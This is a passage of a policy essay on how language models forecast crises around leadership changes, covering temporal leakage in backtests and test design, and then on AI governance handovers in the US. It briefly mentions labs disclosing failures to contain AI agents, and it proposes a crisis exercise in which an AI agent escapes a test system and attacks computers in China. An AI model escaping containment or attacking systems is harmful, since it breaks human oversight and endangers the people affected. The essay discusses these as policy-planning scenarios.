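Unlike the Brier score, this score rewards overconfidence. If each event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 80% can expect a score of 0.68, while one who always says 100% can expect 0.80. GPT-5.4's low score may therefore partly reflect its caution. The researchers acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the scores, and they rely more on the models' written reasoning.

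### What the models expected of an untested leader

The models averaged 0.79 on the nine questions about oil, gas and shipping, but 0.67 on the seven about Iran's leadership and diplomatic signals. The researchers concluded that models are better at tracing the economic effects of a war than at judging ambiguous political intentions.

The questions about the succession itself don't fit this conclusion very well. The models averaged 0.76 on these three questions, better than their 0.73 on the questions that followed the attacks on oil tankers. The low political average came from four questions about Iran's apology to neighbouring countries on 6 March. The models averaged 0.33 on one of these, about whether bodies such as the European Union or the United Nations would push for negotiations. Three questions about one succession are too few to show that models forecast successions well, but they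 don't show a weakness either.

All five models gave a 70% to 85% chance that the new leadership would escalate rather than negotiate. GPT-5.4's rationale was that in states like Iran "new leaders often consolidate authority by demonstrating resolve, not compromise". Claude's was that Mojtaba Khamenei had to establish his credibility with hardliners in the Revolutionary Guards. Both rationales describe one half of the turnover trap, the new leader's wish to look tough. The models' scores varied more, from 0.35 to 0.85, on whether the succession would set off unrest inside Iran.

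The forecasts of escalation were reasonable, but they don't show how much weight the models gave to the change of leader. A few days earlier, in answers that mostly assumed Ali Khamenei was still in power, the models had put the chance that Iran would retaliate for an attack at between 80% and 95%. A country under heavy bombardment will probably keep fighting no matter who leads it. To isolate the effect of an untested leader, the researchers would have needed to ask the same question about a scenario in which Khamenei had survived.

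### An appointment reported too early

One of Claude's answers in the study includes information from after the question's date. The question for 28 February, the day of the first strikes, was whether Iran was likely to retaliate. Claude's answer lists Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader among the known facts, but the study dates the appointment to 3 March, and Iran did not announce it until 9 March. No article published before the strikes could have reported it, because his father was still alive.

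The same answer mentions Iranian missile strikes on American bases in five countries, the event Claude had to predict. Claude gave a probability of 95%, the highest of the five forecasts, and so got the best score on that question. Another of Claude's answers for 28 February also discusses the appointment.

The most likely explanation is that news sites update their pages after publication. The researchers selected articles by publication date but often had to fetch the text from the page itself, so a page first published on 27 February could have contained March news by the time they copied it. Claude's answer describes its sources as articles from late January to late February, which fits this explanation. However, the other four models supposedly received the same articles, and their answers treat an attack on Iran as something that might still happen. The researchers may instead have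 sent Claude the wrong articles or filed a later answer under the wrong date.

The error barely changed the scores. Without Claude's answer, the average for that question would have been 0.86 instead of 0.88. The error is a bigger problem for the study's account of how models reason about successions. The researchers quote Claude's other 28 February answer to show how models responded to a sudden leadership vacancy, but Claude already had the successor's name.

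It also weakens the study's main safeguard. The models were trained before the war, but the articles they were given were screened for later news only by publication date. If one late fact got past that filter, others may have too, and most would be harder to notice than the name of a supreme leader. Anyone with the articles supplied for 28 February could find out what went wrong by searching them for reports of the appointment.

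### Temporal leakage

Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster and inflates its score. It is mainly a problem for backtests, in which researchers ask a model to "forecast" events that have already happened. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines the size of the leakage as the average amount by which a backtest understates the error a model would have made using only information available by the forecast date.

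Filtering search results by date does not prevent later information from leaking into them. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and searched Google for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer.

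Two of the examples concern rivals of the United States. For a question from November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a missile database that dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, it returned a timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and included no war, so a model could infer that the answer was no.

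Leaks like these can make a poor forecaster look good. El Lahib and colleagues tested a model on 93 questions from 2025. Given only pages without leaks, it had a Brier score of 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Given the pages with serious leaks, its score improved to 0.11. The share of pages with later information was 46% for questions from 2021 and 27% for those from 2025, presumably because older pages have had more time to change. A test run within weeks of the events, like the one on the Iran war, should therefore be less affected than most, though news pages change fastest in the first hours of a crisis.

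A model may also remember the outcome from its training data. Some researchers have tried to solve this by telling the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this instruction on nine models and 477 questions. They compared questions whose outcomes every model could have seen in training with questions that had resolved too late for any of them. The instruction closed only 48% of the accuracy gap between the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy coverage of elections and similar events makes this knowledge harder to suppress.

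The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered that period and GPT-5.1's did not. DeepSeek had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204, although the two were about equally accurate on questions outside both models' training data.

Reading a model's reasoning catches only some leaks of later information. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method that splits the reasoning into claims and checks when each one became known. It would easily have caught a mention of Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment. But Li and colleagues found that models' forecasts could benefit from knowing the outcome even when their reasoning didn't refer to later events. Models trained to reason at length wrote the cleanest explanations, but their forecasts benefited the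 most.

These results mean that the famous cases can't be used as tests. A model has been trained on hundreds of accounts of Kennedy and Khrushchev or of Frederick's invasion of Silesia, and telling it that the year is 1740 will not remove what it learned from them. The same problem applies to any handover before the model's training ended.

### Leaks in the questions themselves

Even a carefully dated question can reveal its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the question is being scored in 2025 can deduce that she did not.

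Questions about leaders' survival are especially prone to revealing their answers through how they were selected. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects resolved questions of the form "Will this president leave office before 2030?" All of them must have resolved yes, because the answer can't be no until 2030. A model that learned this pattern would appear very good at predicting the fall of governments. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed.

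They also warn that a model may copy human forecasts, and the Iran war test contains a possible example. Qwen's reasoning about whether Iran would retaliate cites a news report that put the chance of American military action at 90%, then gives the same probability for retaliation. That number was reasonable, but Qwen may have taken it from the report.

The safest test uses questions that nobody can answer yet. ForecastBench, a benchmark updated as events unfold, uses such questions and lets researchers compare models with human forecasters. But a high rank on it would not show that a model handles transitions well. Paleka and colleagues examined 6,402 of its questions and found that half came from a single database of armed conflict and followed a few fixed templates, such as whether violence in a region would increase. Only 335 were about politics and government. A model could match expert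 forecasters on this mix by extrapolating recent trends, but those trends might be misleading when a leader changes.

### Updating on news and leaning towards force

When a leader dies suddenly, a forecaster has to decide how much to revise their forecast. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) paired Metaculus questions with news articles to create 1,613 cases. They asked each model for a forecast before and after showing it the news, then compared its revision with the change in the average human forecast over the same period. The models often revised their forecasts in the right direction but by much too little.

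That study tested only small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the largest models may do better. Comparing models with people can also mislead when leaders change. If human forecasters believe that rivals test new leaders, they may raise their forecasts too much after a handover. A model that raised its forecasts less would then be more accurate but appear too cautious.

A model's tendency to favor some government actions over others may also cause errors in its forecasts. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested which actions eight models recommended in 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. DeepSeek V3, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

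The researchers first wrote the scenarios about "Actor A" and "Actor B", then substituted the names of real countries. According to CSIS's project website, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Claude chose force about 17% of the time and Llama about 45% when the only alternative was not to escalate. Both were more likely to recommend escalation when advising France and Britain than when advising the other countries shown.

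The eight models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. The figures also measure recommendations, and a model could advise restraint while correctly predicting that a government will attack. But the same assistant might both forecast a crisis and advise on the response. If it overestimated the danger of a handover and also tended to recommend force, one error would reinforce the other.

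### A test built around changes of leader

The studies above provide most of what a stress test on transitions needs. None compares forecasts for new and established leaders while holding everything else constant, so the design below is partly inference.

| Test | What the tester changes | Warning sign | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched questions | The date: the same question about the same two rivals, inside and outside a transition window | The forecast rises far more than research on new leaders supports | Inference from that research |
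| Placebo handover | An invented change in a post with no power over foreign policy | The forecast rises as much as for a new head of government | Inference, by analogy with moving election dates at random |
| Single edit | Only the leader's time in office, or only the leader's party | The chance of a new dispute jumps, or the chance of escalation does not move | CSIS swapped countries; applying the method to leaders is inference |
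| Sudden death | A dated news bulletin, introduced after the first forecast | The forecast barely moves, or stays high after an undisputed succession | Yuan and colleagues compared forecasts before and after news; using a leader's death is inference |

To create matched questions, a tester might ask in the second month of a presidency whether a particular rival will threaten or use force against the country in the next eight weeks, then ask the same question at the same time of year in the middle of the term. Matching the time of year helps control for regular events such as military exercises. The tester should fix the time windows and wording before anyone knows the outcomes.

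Learning from outcomes whether new leaders face a slightly higher risk would take thousands of cases, but a tester can immediately see how much higher a model's forecasts are for new leaders. Forecasts of 2% for an established leader and 13% for a new one imply a relative risk of 6.5, whereas the largest study of leaders' tenure found relative risks very close to 1 for becoming a target. That study could have missed a brief increase in risk, so a moderately higher forecast would be defensible. A sixfold increase would need some other reason, such as an unusually hostile rival.

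Because the two dates in a matched pair will differ in other ways, the test also needs edited questions. The tester gives the model a briefing on two rival states and changes a single sentence, so that the president took office either three weeks or six years ago. Another version changes whether she belongs to her predecessor's party. Wu, Licht and Wolford found that disputes were more likely to escalate early in a leader's tenure if she came from a different party than her predecessor, so these edits should change a good forecaster's estimate of whether a dispute will escalate. They should have much less effect on its estimate of whether a dispute will begin.

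Editing facts about a real leader is a problem because the model's training data may include the true ones. Invented countries avoid this, but a model might treat the exercise as fiction and answer carelessly. Using real news does not entirely remove that risk. In the Iran war test, Qwen's reasoning first described the articles as "simulated future news from 2026" and then treated them as real.

A placebo test shows whether the model is reacting to the substance of a handover or just to the vocabulary. For example, a briefing about an invented country could announce a new president whose role is largely ceremonial, like that of Germany's president, while the prime minister who controls the army stays in place. The forecast chance of war should hardly change. The tester should also repeat each question several times and make trivial edits, such as changing the leader's home town, to measure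 how much the forecasts vary when nothing relevant has changed. Li and colleagues averaged three runs of every question for a similar reason.

In the sudden-death test, the leader should die of natural causes, because a killing by a foreign power would by itself justify a higher forecast. Before announcing the death, the tester asks for the chance of a crisis if the leader stays and if she leaves office. Suppose the model's forecasts are 4% and 6%, and its overall forecast is 4.2%, as in the earlier example. After the death is announced, the overall forecast should rise to about 6%. A rise to 5% would be less than half the increase implied by the earlier forecasts, and a rise to 20% would be an overreaction.

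The tester can detect both errors without waiting to see whether a crisis happens. A second bulletin can then announce either that the named heir has taken over unopposed or that two generals each claim the succession. A good forecaster's answers should differ between the two versions, and differ most on questions about civil war.

Testers need real cases to show that a model is accurate, though invented ones can show that it is inconsistent. Roughly 40 new leaders take office worldwide each year. If a tester asks the model the same questions about many pairs of rivals every few weeks, some leaders will die or lose power unexpectedly, and the tester will have forecasts from just before and just after. This method is slow, but it avoids leakage almost completely if the model stays unchanged and the tester saves the news supplied to it on the day of each forecast.

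### Scoring forecasts of rare crises

If the true chance of a dispute in a transition window is 3%, a forecaster who ignores the window and says 2% adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, while one who overreacts to it and says 13% adds 0.10², or 0.01, a hundred times as much.

The Brier score therefore makes exaggerating the danger much easier to detect than ignoring it. Over 90 independent questions, the alarmist forecaster predicts about 12 disputes, but only about three occur. Those 90 questions are just enough for an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% threshold, that it scores worse than a forecaster who says 3%. Showing the same for the forecaster who says 2% would take about 9,100 questions. In any test of realistic size, a model that ignored transitions would look as good as one that judged them perfectly.

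Mixing these questions with questions about more common events makes this worse. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicted the rare events perfectly but answered 50% to every other question would score about 0.125 (lower is better). One who learned nothing about the rare events but improved moderately on the others would appear better, with a score of about 0.1. Testers should therefore report scores for transition windows separately.

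Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the logarithmic score and calibration as well as the Brier score. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it severely penalizes anyone who treats an event as nearly impossible just before it occurs. If the true risk is 3%, saying 0.3% adds only 0.0007 to the expected Brier score, about a fourteenth as much as saying 13%. With natural logarithms, the same two forecasts add 0.042 and 0.062 to the expected logarithmic penalty. A tester worried about missed warnings should prefer the logarithmic score, though it does not help much with a forecaster who says 2%.

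Forecasts about a transition also tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose an incumbent and a challenger are equally likely to win an election, and 20 questions will all resolve as yes if the challenger wins and as no if the incumbent does. A forecaster who says 50% to all of them gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who says 100% to all of them gets either a perfect 0 or the worst possible score of 1, for an expected score of 0.5. If several models make such extreme forecasts, one of them will probably top the ranking. Paleka and colleagues advise testing forecasters over several separate periods, which in this case means several elections.

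### When a false alarm is worth having

A government cares about the consequences of acting on a forecast, which the forecast's score may not reflect. Suppose a precaution, such as moving a warship into the region, costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 40 units if a dispute broke out. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of a dispute is above 1/40, or 2.5%.

With a true risk of 3%, the government should take the precaution, because doing nothing has an expected loss of 1.2, which is 0.2 more than if it acts. It would do nothing if it relied on the forecast of 2%, but would take the precaution if it relied on the alarmist forecast of 13%. The government would therefore be better off with the alarmist forecaster, even though that forecaster has the worse Brier score.

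If the possible loss is only 10, however, the precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 10%. The expected loss from doing nothing is then 0.3. Given the 13% forecast, the government would spend 1 unit on a precaution it did not need, leaving it worse off by 0.7.

The alarm leads to a better decision than the 2% forecast if the threshold for acting lies between 2% and 3%, and to a worse one if it lies between 3% and 13%. Below 2% or above 13%, both forecasts lead to the same action. For example, a government should keep a senior official on duty through an inauguration on either forecast, because doing so costs little. Neither forecast would justify calling up the reserves if that made sense only above a 20% risk.

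A decision-maker should therefore prefer the alarm when a missed crisis would be disastrous, the precaution takes fairly little money or effort, and the alternative is a forecaster who overlooks the danger. An accurate forecast of 3% would be better still, since she could set a low threshold herself without guessing how much the forecaster had exaggerated. A forecaster who exaggerates at every handover also loses credibility and may be ignored in the one case that deserves attention.

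The calculation assumes that the precaution does not change the risk. During a transition it might, because a rival unsure of a new leader's intentions could mistake a precautionary warship deployment for the start of an attack. The threshold for visible military measures should therefore be higher than their cost alone suggests. Quiet measures, such as filling vacant posts or staying in contact with the rival's government, don't carry the same danger.

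## Handovers in the government of AI

Filling vacant posts and staying in contact with a rival are also sensible precautions when authority over AI changes hands. An AI governance handover is a change in who holds authority over AI rules, oversight bodies or incident response. It usually, but not always, follows an election. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule on access to AI chips. The agency stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (BIS 2026), which suggests that authority had shifted within the government although the president had not changed.

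During such a handover, a foreign rival could take advantage of disrupted oversight, for instance by stealing a model or buying restricted chips. Companies could time a risky release, or their lobbying, to the weeks when nobody is clearly in charge. The outgoing government could also do harm by rushing out rules, or the incoming one by reversing them carelessly. A careless reversal can do harm even if the second premise, that rivals time their actions to transitions, is false.

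The American handover of January 2025 is the best test so far, because official documents record what changed and when.

### The repeal of Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, in October 2023. According to Brookings, it required developers of advanced AI systems to share safety test results with the government, and required cloud providers to check who their customers were. Brookings predicted in 2024 that losing these requirements would be the most significant effect of repealing the order. Arnett, however, wrote in *AI Governance in Transition* that none of Biden's AI directives had introduced specific regulations for companies.

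The two accounts differ because the reporting system was unfinished. The Commerce Department had used emergency powers over industry to demand some reports in early 2024. In September it proposed quarterly reports from anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Biden left office before it finished that rule or a similar one for cloud providers. The repeal therefore ended the reporting demands before regular reporting began.

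Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, along with 77 other orders and memoranda. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists them all, including two documents from 3 January that named who would run the White House science office and the National Cyber Director's office if their top posts fell vacant. Trump cancelled both documents on the day the posts fell vacant. A general law on vacancies still provided for acting heads, so the cancellation probably did little harm.

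The same order gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. One of these memoranda, from October 2024, told the military and intelligence agencies how to use AI, so the agencies spent the first weeks of the new presidency following instructions that Trump might soon withdraw. Trump did not revoke the order behind the plan to make cloud providers identify foreign customers. He had signed that order himself on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term.

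### The chip-export rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration released its "diffusion" rule on AI exports. It argued in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The rule required licences to export advanced chips, and the weights of the most advanced models, to most of the world. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training.)

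The rule took effect at once, but companies did not have to comply with its main requirements until 15 May, 120 days after publication. Trump was president for the last 115 of those days, so Biden's officials had in effect written a rule for his administration to enforce. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, his administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it later.

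The Commerce Department announced the repeal of the diffusion rule in a press release, but a press release cannot repeal a regulation. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, pointed out that the government has five years to pursue violations, so an exporter who relied on the press release could still be at risk under the next president.

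The announcement also put an older restriction in doubt. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries in other countries. As BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains, the diffusion rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a different section of the regulations as part of the new worldwide licence. When the department stopped enforcing the worldwide licence, exporters could question whether the older requirement still applied. The department answered on 31 May 2026 that it had applied all along.

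Chinese companies may have used the intervening year to buy chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters source in the supply chain who put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands, but that estimate comes from one anonymous person. Nvidia, the main supplier, also said the department had told it directly that it needed licences. Officials disagreed about whether their policy had left a gap, according to *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026).

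Even if the estimate is right, the buyers were not exploiting a distracted new government. The doubt arose almost four months after the inauguration, when the official in charge of export controls was in post and had given the instruction himself. Both administrations also had to make mistakes for the doubt to arise. Dropping the new rule would not have affected the older requirement if Biden's officials had left it where it was, and Trump's officials could have prevented the doubt by adding one sentence about Chinese subsidiaries to the press release.

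The replacement was slow to arrive. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the department withdrew a draft rule on worldwide chip permits in March 2026. On 19 November, the department rescinded most of the diffusion rule through a new rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule also requires licences for chips going to foreign data centres that provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

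The new rule came less than two weeks after the midterms, so its timing suggests a lame-duck measure. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) instead describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Both explanations may be partly right, since Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions of intense oversight by the new Congress. Like Biden's rule, it took effect before the public could comment, so outgoing governments are not the only ones that make rules in haste.

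### From safety institute to standards centre

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, tested advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In early January 2025, according to Arnett, Trump had not yet nominated anyone to lead NIST or the institute. The institute's future stayed uncertain until 3 June, when the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

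The centre stayed within NIST and was to make voluntary agreements with developers and test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its new tasks included searching foreign AI systems for hidden back doors and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, sees the core mission continuing under a new name, while Carvao (2025) sees a shift from long-term risk to speed and competitiveness.

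MacKenzie's point matters more for responding to a crisis. A government that suddenly needs to know whether a model can help attack a power grid needs people who can test it, whatever their office is called. The institute could never compel a company to cooperate, so renaming it did not end any legal duty. The announcement does not show whether the institute tested fewer models during the 134 days of uncertainty.

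### Who used the gaps?

| Duty | What happened to it | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports of safety tests to the federal government | Ended on 20 January 2025, with no binding replacement by August 2026 | None |
| Worldwide licences for chips and model weights | The government never enforced them, and rescinded most of the rule after 18 months | None, because nobody had yet had to comply |
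| Licences for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies | In doubt for 383 days | Possible, on one anonymous estimate |
| Voluntary testing agreements | Continued as a method under the renamed centre | None |

The absence of known exploitation is weaker evidence for the first duty than for the others, because without reports the government was less likely to find out if a developer had behaved badly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI responded that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones (LawAI (2026)). California had begun to require large developers to report critical safety incidents that January, but a state has fewer means of responding to them than the federal government.

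The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed American investors, on 20 January 2025, the day of the handover. The date alone does not show that the handover prompted a foreign challenge. The repealed reporting duties were aimed at American developers. DeepSeek had also shown a preview of R1 in November and published its underlying model in December, and the January release was the next step. At two major releases a month across the industry, about five would fall between the election and the inauguration by chance.

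There is better evidence that companies timed their lobbying. Nvidia attacked the diffusion rule on the day Biden released it and praised the first Trump administration's approach to AI in the same statement, presumably with the incoming president in mind. The new government dropped the rule four months later, though foreign governments had also objected to it. This supports a mild version of the second premise. Companies responded to the handover by publicly asking a new government to change a policy, which is ordinary politics.

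### OpenAI's contested succession

Companies that build AI also have handovers, and the best-known one became a succession crisis. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board appointed an interim successor and then a second one two days later. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

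The board had the legal authority to choose the chief executive, but the employees would not accept its choice. The employees faced the same coordination problem as nobles whose king has no heir, and Microsoft's offer of jobs eased it by letting them leave together. Microsoft was therefore an outside company that acted during the gap and helped decide the result, but it was also OpenAI's largest investor and had an obvious interest in ending the crisis.

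The episode shows how quickly oversight inside a company can change. OpenAI had designed its board to put safety ahead of profit. A government that relied on that board to stop a dangerous project would have found different people in charge of the board a week later. No rival is known to have stolen anything from OpenAI that week, and OpenAI is not known to have released anything unsafe.

### January 2027

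Democrats take control of Congress on 3 January 2027, which gives them the power to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and decide which bills get a vote. Trump stays in office, so the officials who would respond to an AI incident will report to the same president before and after the handover. A foreign rival therefore gains little by acting during the handover.

Several deadlines fall in the lame-duck session. A 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about cyberattacks expires on 11 December 2026, as does funding for the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the main civilian cybersecurity agency. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) cites a former official who names Rand Paul, the outgoing chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, as the biggest obstacle to renewing the law.

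Although a rival could easily plan around a published expiry date, these dates come from Congress's habit of passing short extensions. The same law lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, when no handover was under way. The cybersecurity agency has also lost nearly a third of its staff under the present administration, which probably weakens it more than a few weeks of lame-duck politics would.

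A lame-duck session can also strengthen oversight. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which Republicans hope to pass before they lose control, would require every AI product sold to the Defense Department to come with a list of its components. On 1 January 2021, an earlier Congress in its last days overrode Trump's veto of a defence bill that put the national AI research programme into law.

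### January 2029

The presidential handover of January 2029 will be a harder test. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, expects AI to be the most important issue in the 2028 election, and cites two studies that found the capabilities of leading models doubling about every four months. At that rate, capabilities would grow by about half in the 74 days between the election and the inauguration. George W. Bush took six months in office to get a national security team in place in 2001. If the new president took as long, capabilities would have more than quadrupled since the election by the time the team was in place.

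A doubling on such a measure does not mean that the danger has doubled, and the trend may not last until 2028. But delay does more harm when the technology changes this fast. A briefing written in October on what AI agents can do might be out of date by the following summer, while one on Russia's nuclear forces would still be useful.

The new government will also inherit a channel for discussing AI incidents with China, which the United States announced in September 2026. The channel could be needed during the handover even if China makes no attempt to exploit it. Suppose that AI developers have four serious containment failures a year, as many as LawAI counted in a few weeks of 2026, and that these occur at random. The chance of at least one in the 74 days is

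1 − e^(−4 × 74/365) ≈ 56%.

If one failure in ten affected the other country, the chance of an incident that required the channel would be about 8%. That is enough to justify making sure somebody will answer. This argument doesn't depend on the third premise, that crises are more frequent during transitions.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow suggests how a channel can survive handovers. The two governments agreed on it in writing in 1963, permanent staff test it constantly, and it has lasted through every change of president since. Communication with China has been less reliable, but not because of handovers. In August 2022, when neither country was changing leaders, China cut off several military contacts after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. A political quarrel may threaten the incident channel more than the inauguration does.

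A change of president can still interrupt talks. In 2024, Brookings doubted that Biden's official dialogue with China on AI would continue uninterrupted if Trump won. Two years later, Trump's own administration announced the incident channel. This is mildly encouraging for 2029, since it suggests that governments with very different views of AI can both want a way to talk about accidents.

### Making oversight last

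One proposal is to put oversight into statute, because a president can revoke an executive order in a day. One drawback is that passing a law takes longer. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reports that Congress is more willing to regulate AI but that quick action is not guaranteed. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must survive Trump's veto.

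Writing federal AI programmes into law also involves a political trade-off. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would do this for existing programmes but override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). If it overrode California's incident reporting requirements without creating a federal equivalent, the programmes would be more secure but the government would have less information about AI incidents.

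A handover can also matter as much for a statute as it did for the diffusion rule, because a new president may not enforce the statute. Congress passed a law in 2024 that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The ban took effect on 19 January 2025, and the next day, his first in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it.

Another proposal is to rely on career staff, who stay when the president leaves, and to have the outgoing and incoming teams rehearse a crisis together, as they did in January 2009. An exercise for 2029 could begin with an AI agent that has escaped from an American company's test system and is attacking computers in China. The two teams would have to decide who can order the company to act and who contacts the Chinese government. *Preparing for 2029* (Travers, 2026) recommends that the next administration coordinate strategy centrally and leave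 the substantive work to agencies, and an exercise would show whether the agencies knew their responsibilities.

Exercises are inexpensive, but they take up senior officials' time in the weeks when officials have the least to spare. Career experts cost more because AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. These experts can test a model or keep a line of communication open, but they cannot decide to shut down a product. A president who wants a smaller agency can also cut their jobs, as the cuts to the cybersecurity agency show.

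The most ambitious proposal comes from Winter and Bullock, who argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but quickly build the ability to regulate it well later. They reason that AI may transform society within about ten years and that capable institutions take a long time to build. The measures they propose include powers to gather information from companies, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute.

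Winter and Bullock say that their programme would burden companies only negligibly and that taxpayers would bear the cost. With so much at stake, they add, virtually anything that even slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth paying for. But this argument would also justify strict regulation, if that improved the odds too. The case for their programme therefore depends on the claim that it burdens companies very little, which is harder to defend for mandatory testing than for protecting whistleblowers.

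Radical optionality would help most at a handover if the new government inherited working institutions and good information. But the flexibility that lets officials keep a rule up to date also lets their successors make it ineffective. LawAI acknowledges this problem with a related idea, a law that would take effect only once the commerce secretary certified that AI could handle compliance cheaply. An administration opposed to regulation could delay the certificate. It is difficult for Congress to make a rule both easy to update and hard to reverse.

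### Elections are meant to change policy

All these proposals treat continuity as a benefit, but voters sometimes choose a president in order to end a policy. Trump had promised to rescind Biden's AI order on his first day, and his party's platform included the same promise. American Action Forum's *AI Policy in Transition* discussed the repeal before he took office. Supporters of the order can regret the loss of the safety reports, but the repeal was deliberate and expected. A law preventing it would have reduced the election's effect on policy.

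The diffusion rule raises the opposite problem, because continuity would have meant enforcing a policy that the new president rejected and many allies disliked. Biden's officials issued the rule ten weeks after their party lost the election. Giving companies 120 days to comply was a reasonable compromise, because it left the decision to the new administration, which would have to deal with the consequences.

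One reply is to separate policy from capacity. An election should be able to change how strictly a government regulates AI, but any government needs to know who is in charge, what the latest models can do and how to contact the Chinese government. But people disagree about what counts as capacity. Winter and Bullock would include mandatory reports, because a government cannot make good decisions without information. A voter who thinks the government should leave AI companies alone could fairly call the same reports regulation.

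The doubt over Chinese subsidiaries is an easier case. When Trump's officials dropped the diffusion rule, they said they wanted to keep American AI "out of the hands of our adversaries", and Biden's officials had wanted the same. Yet for a year, exporters were unsure whether they needed a licence to sell the most powerful chips to Chinese companies abroad. Preventing that uncertainty would not have overridden any choice the voters had made.
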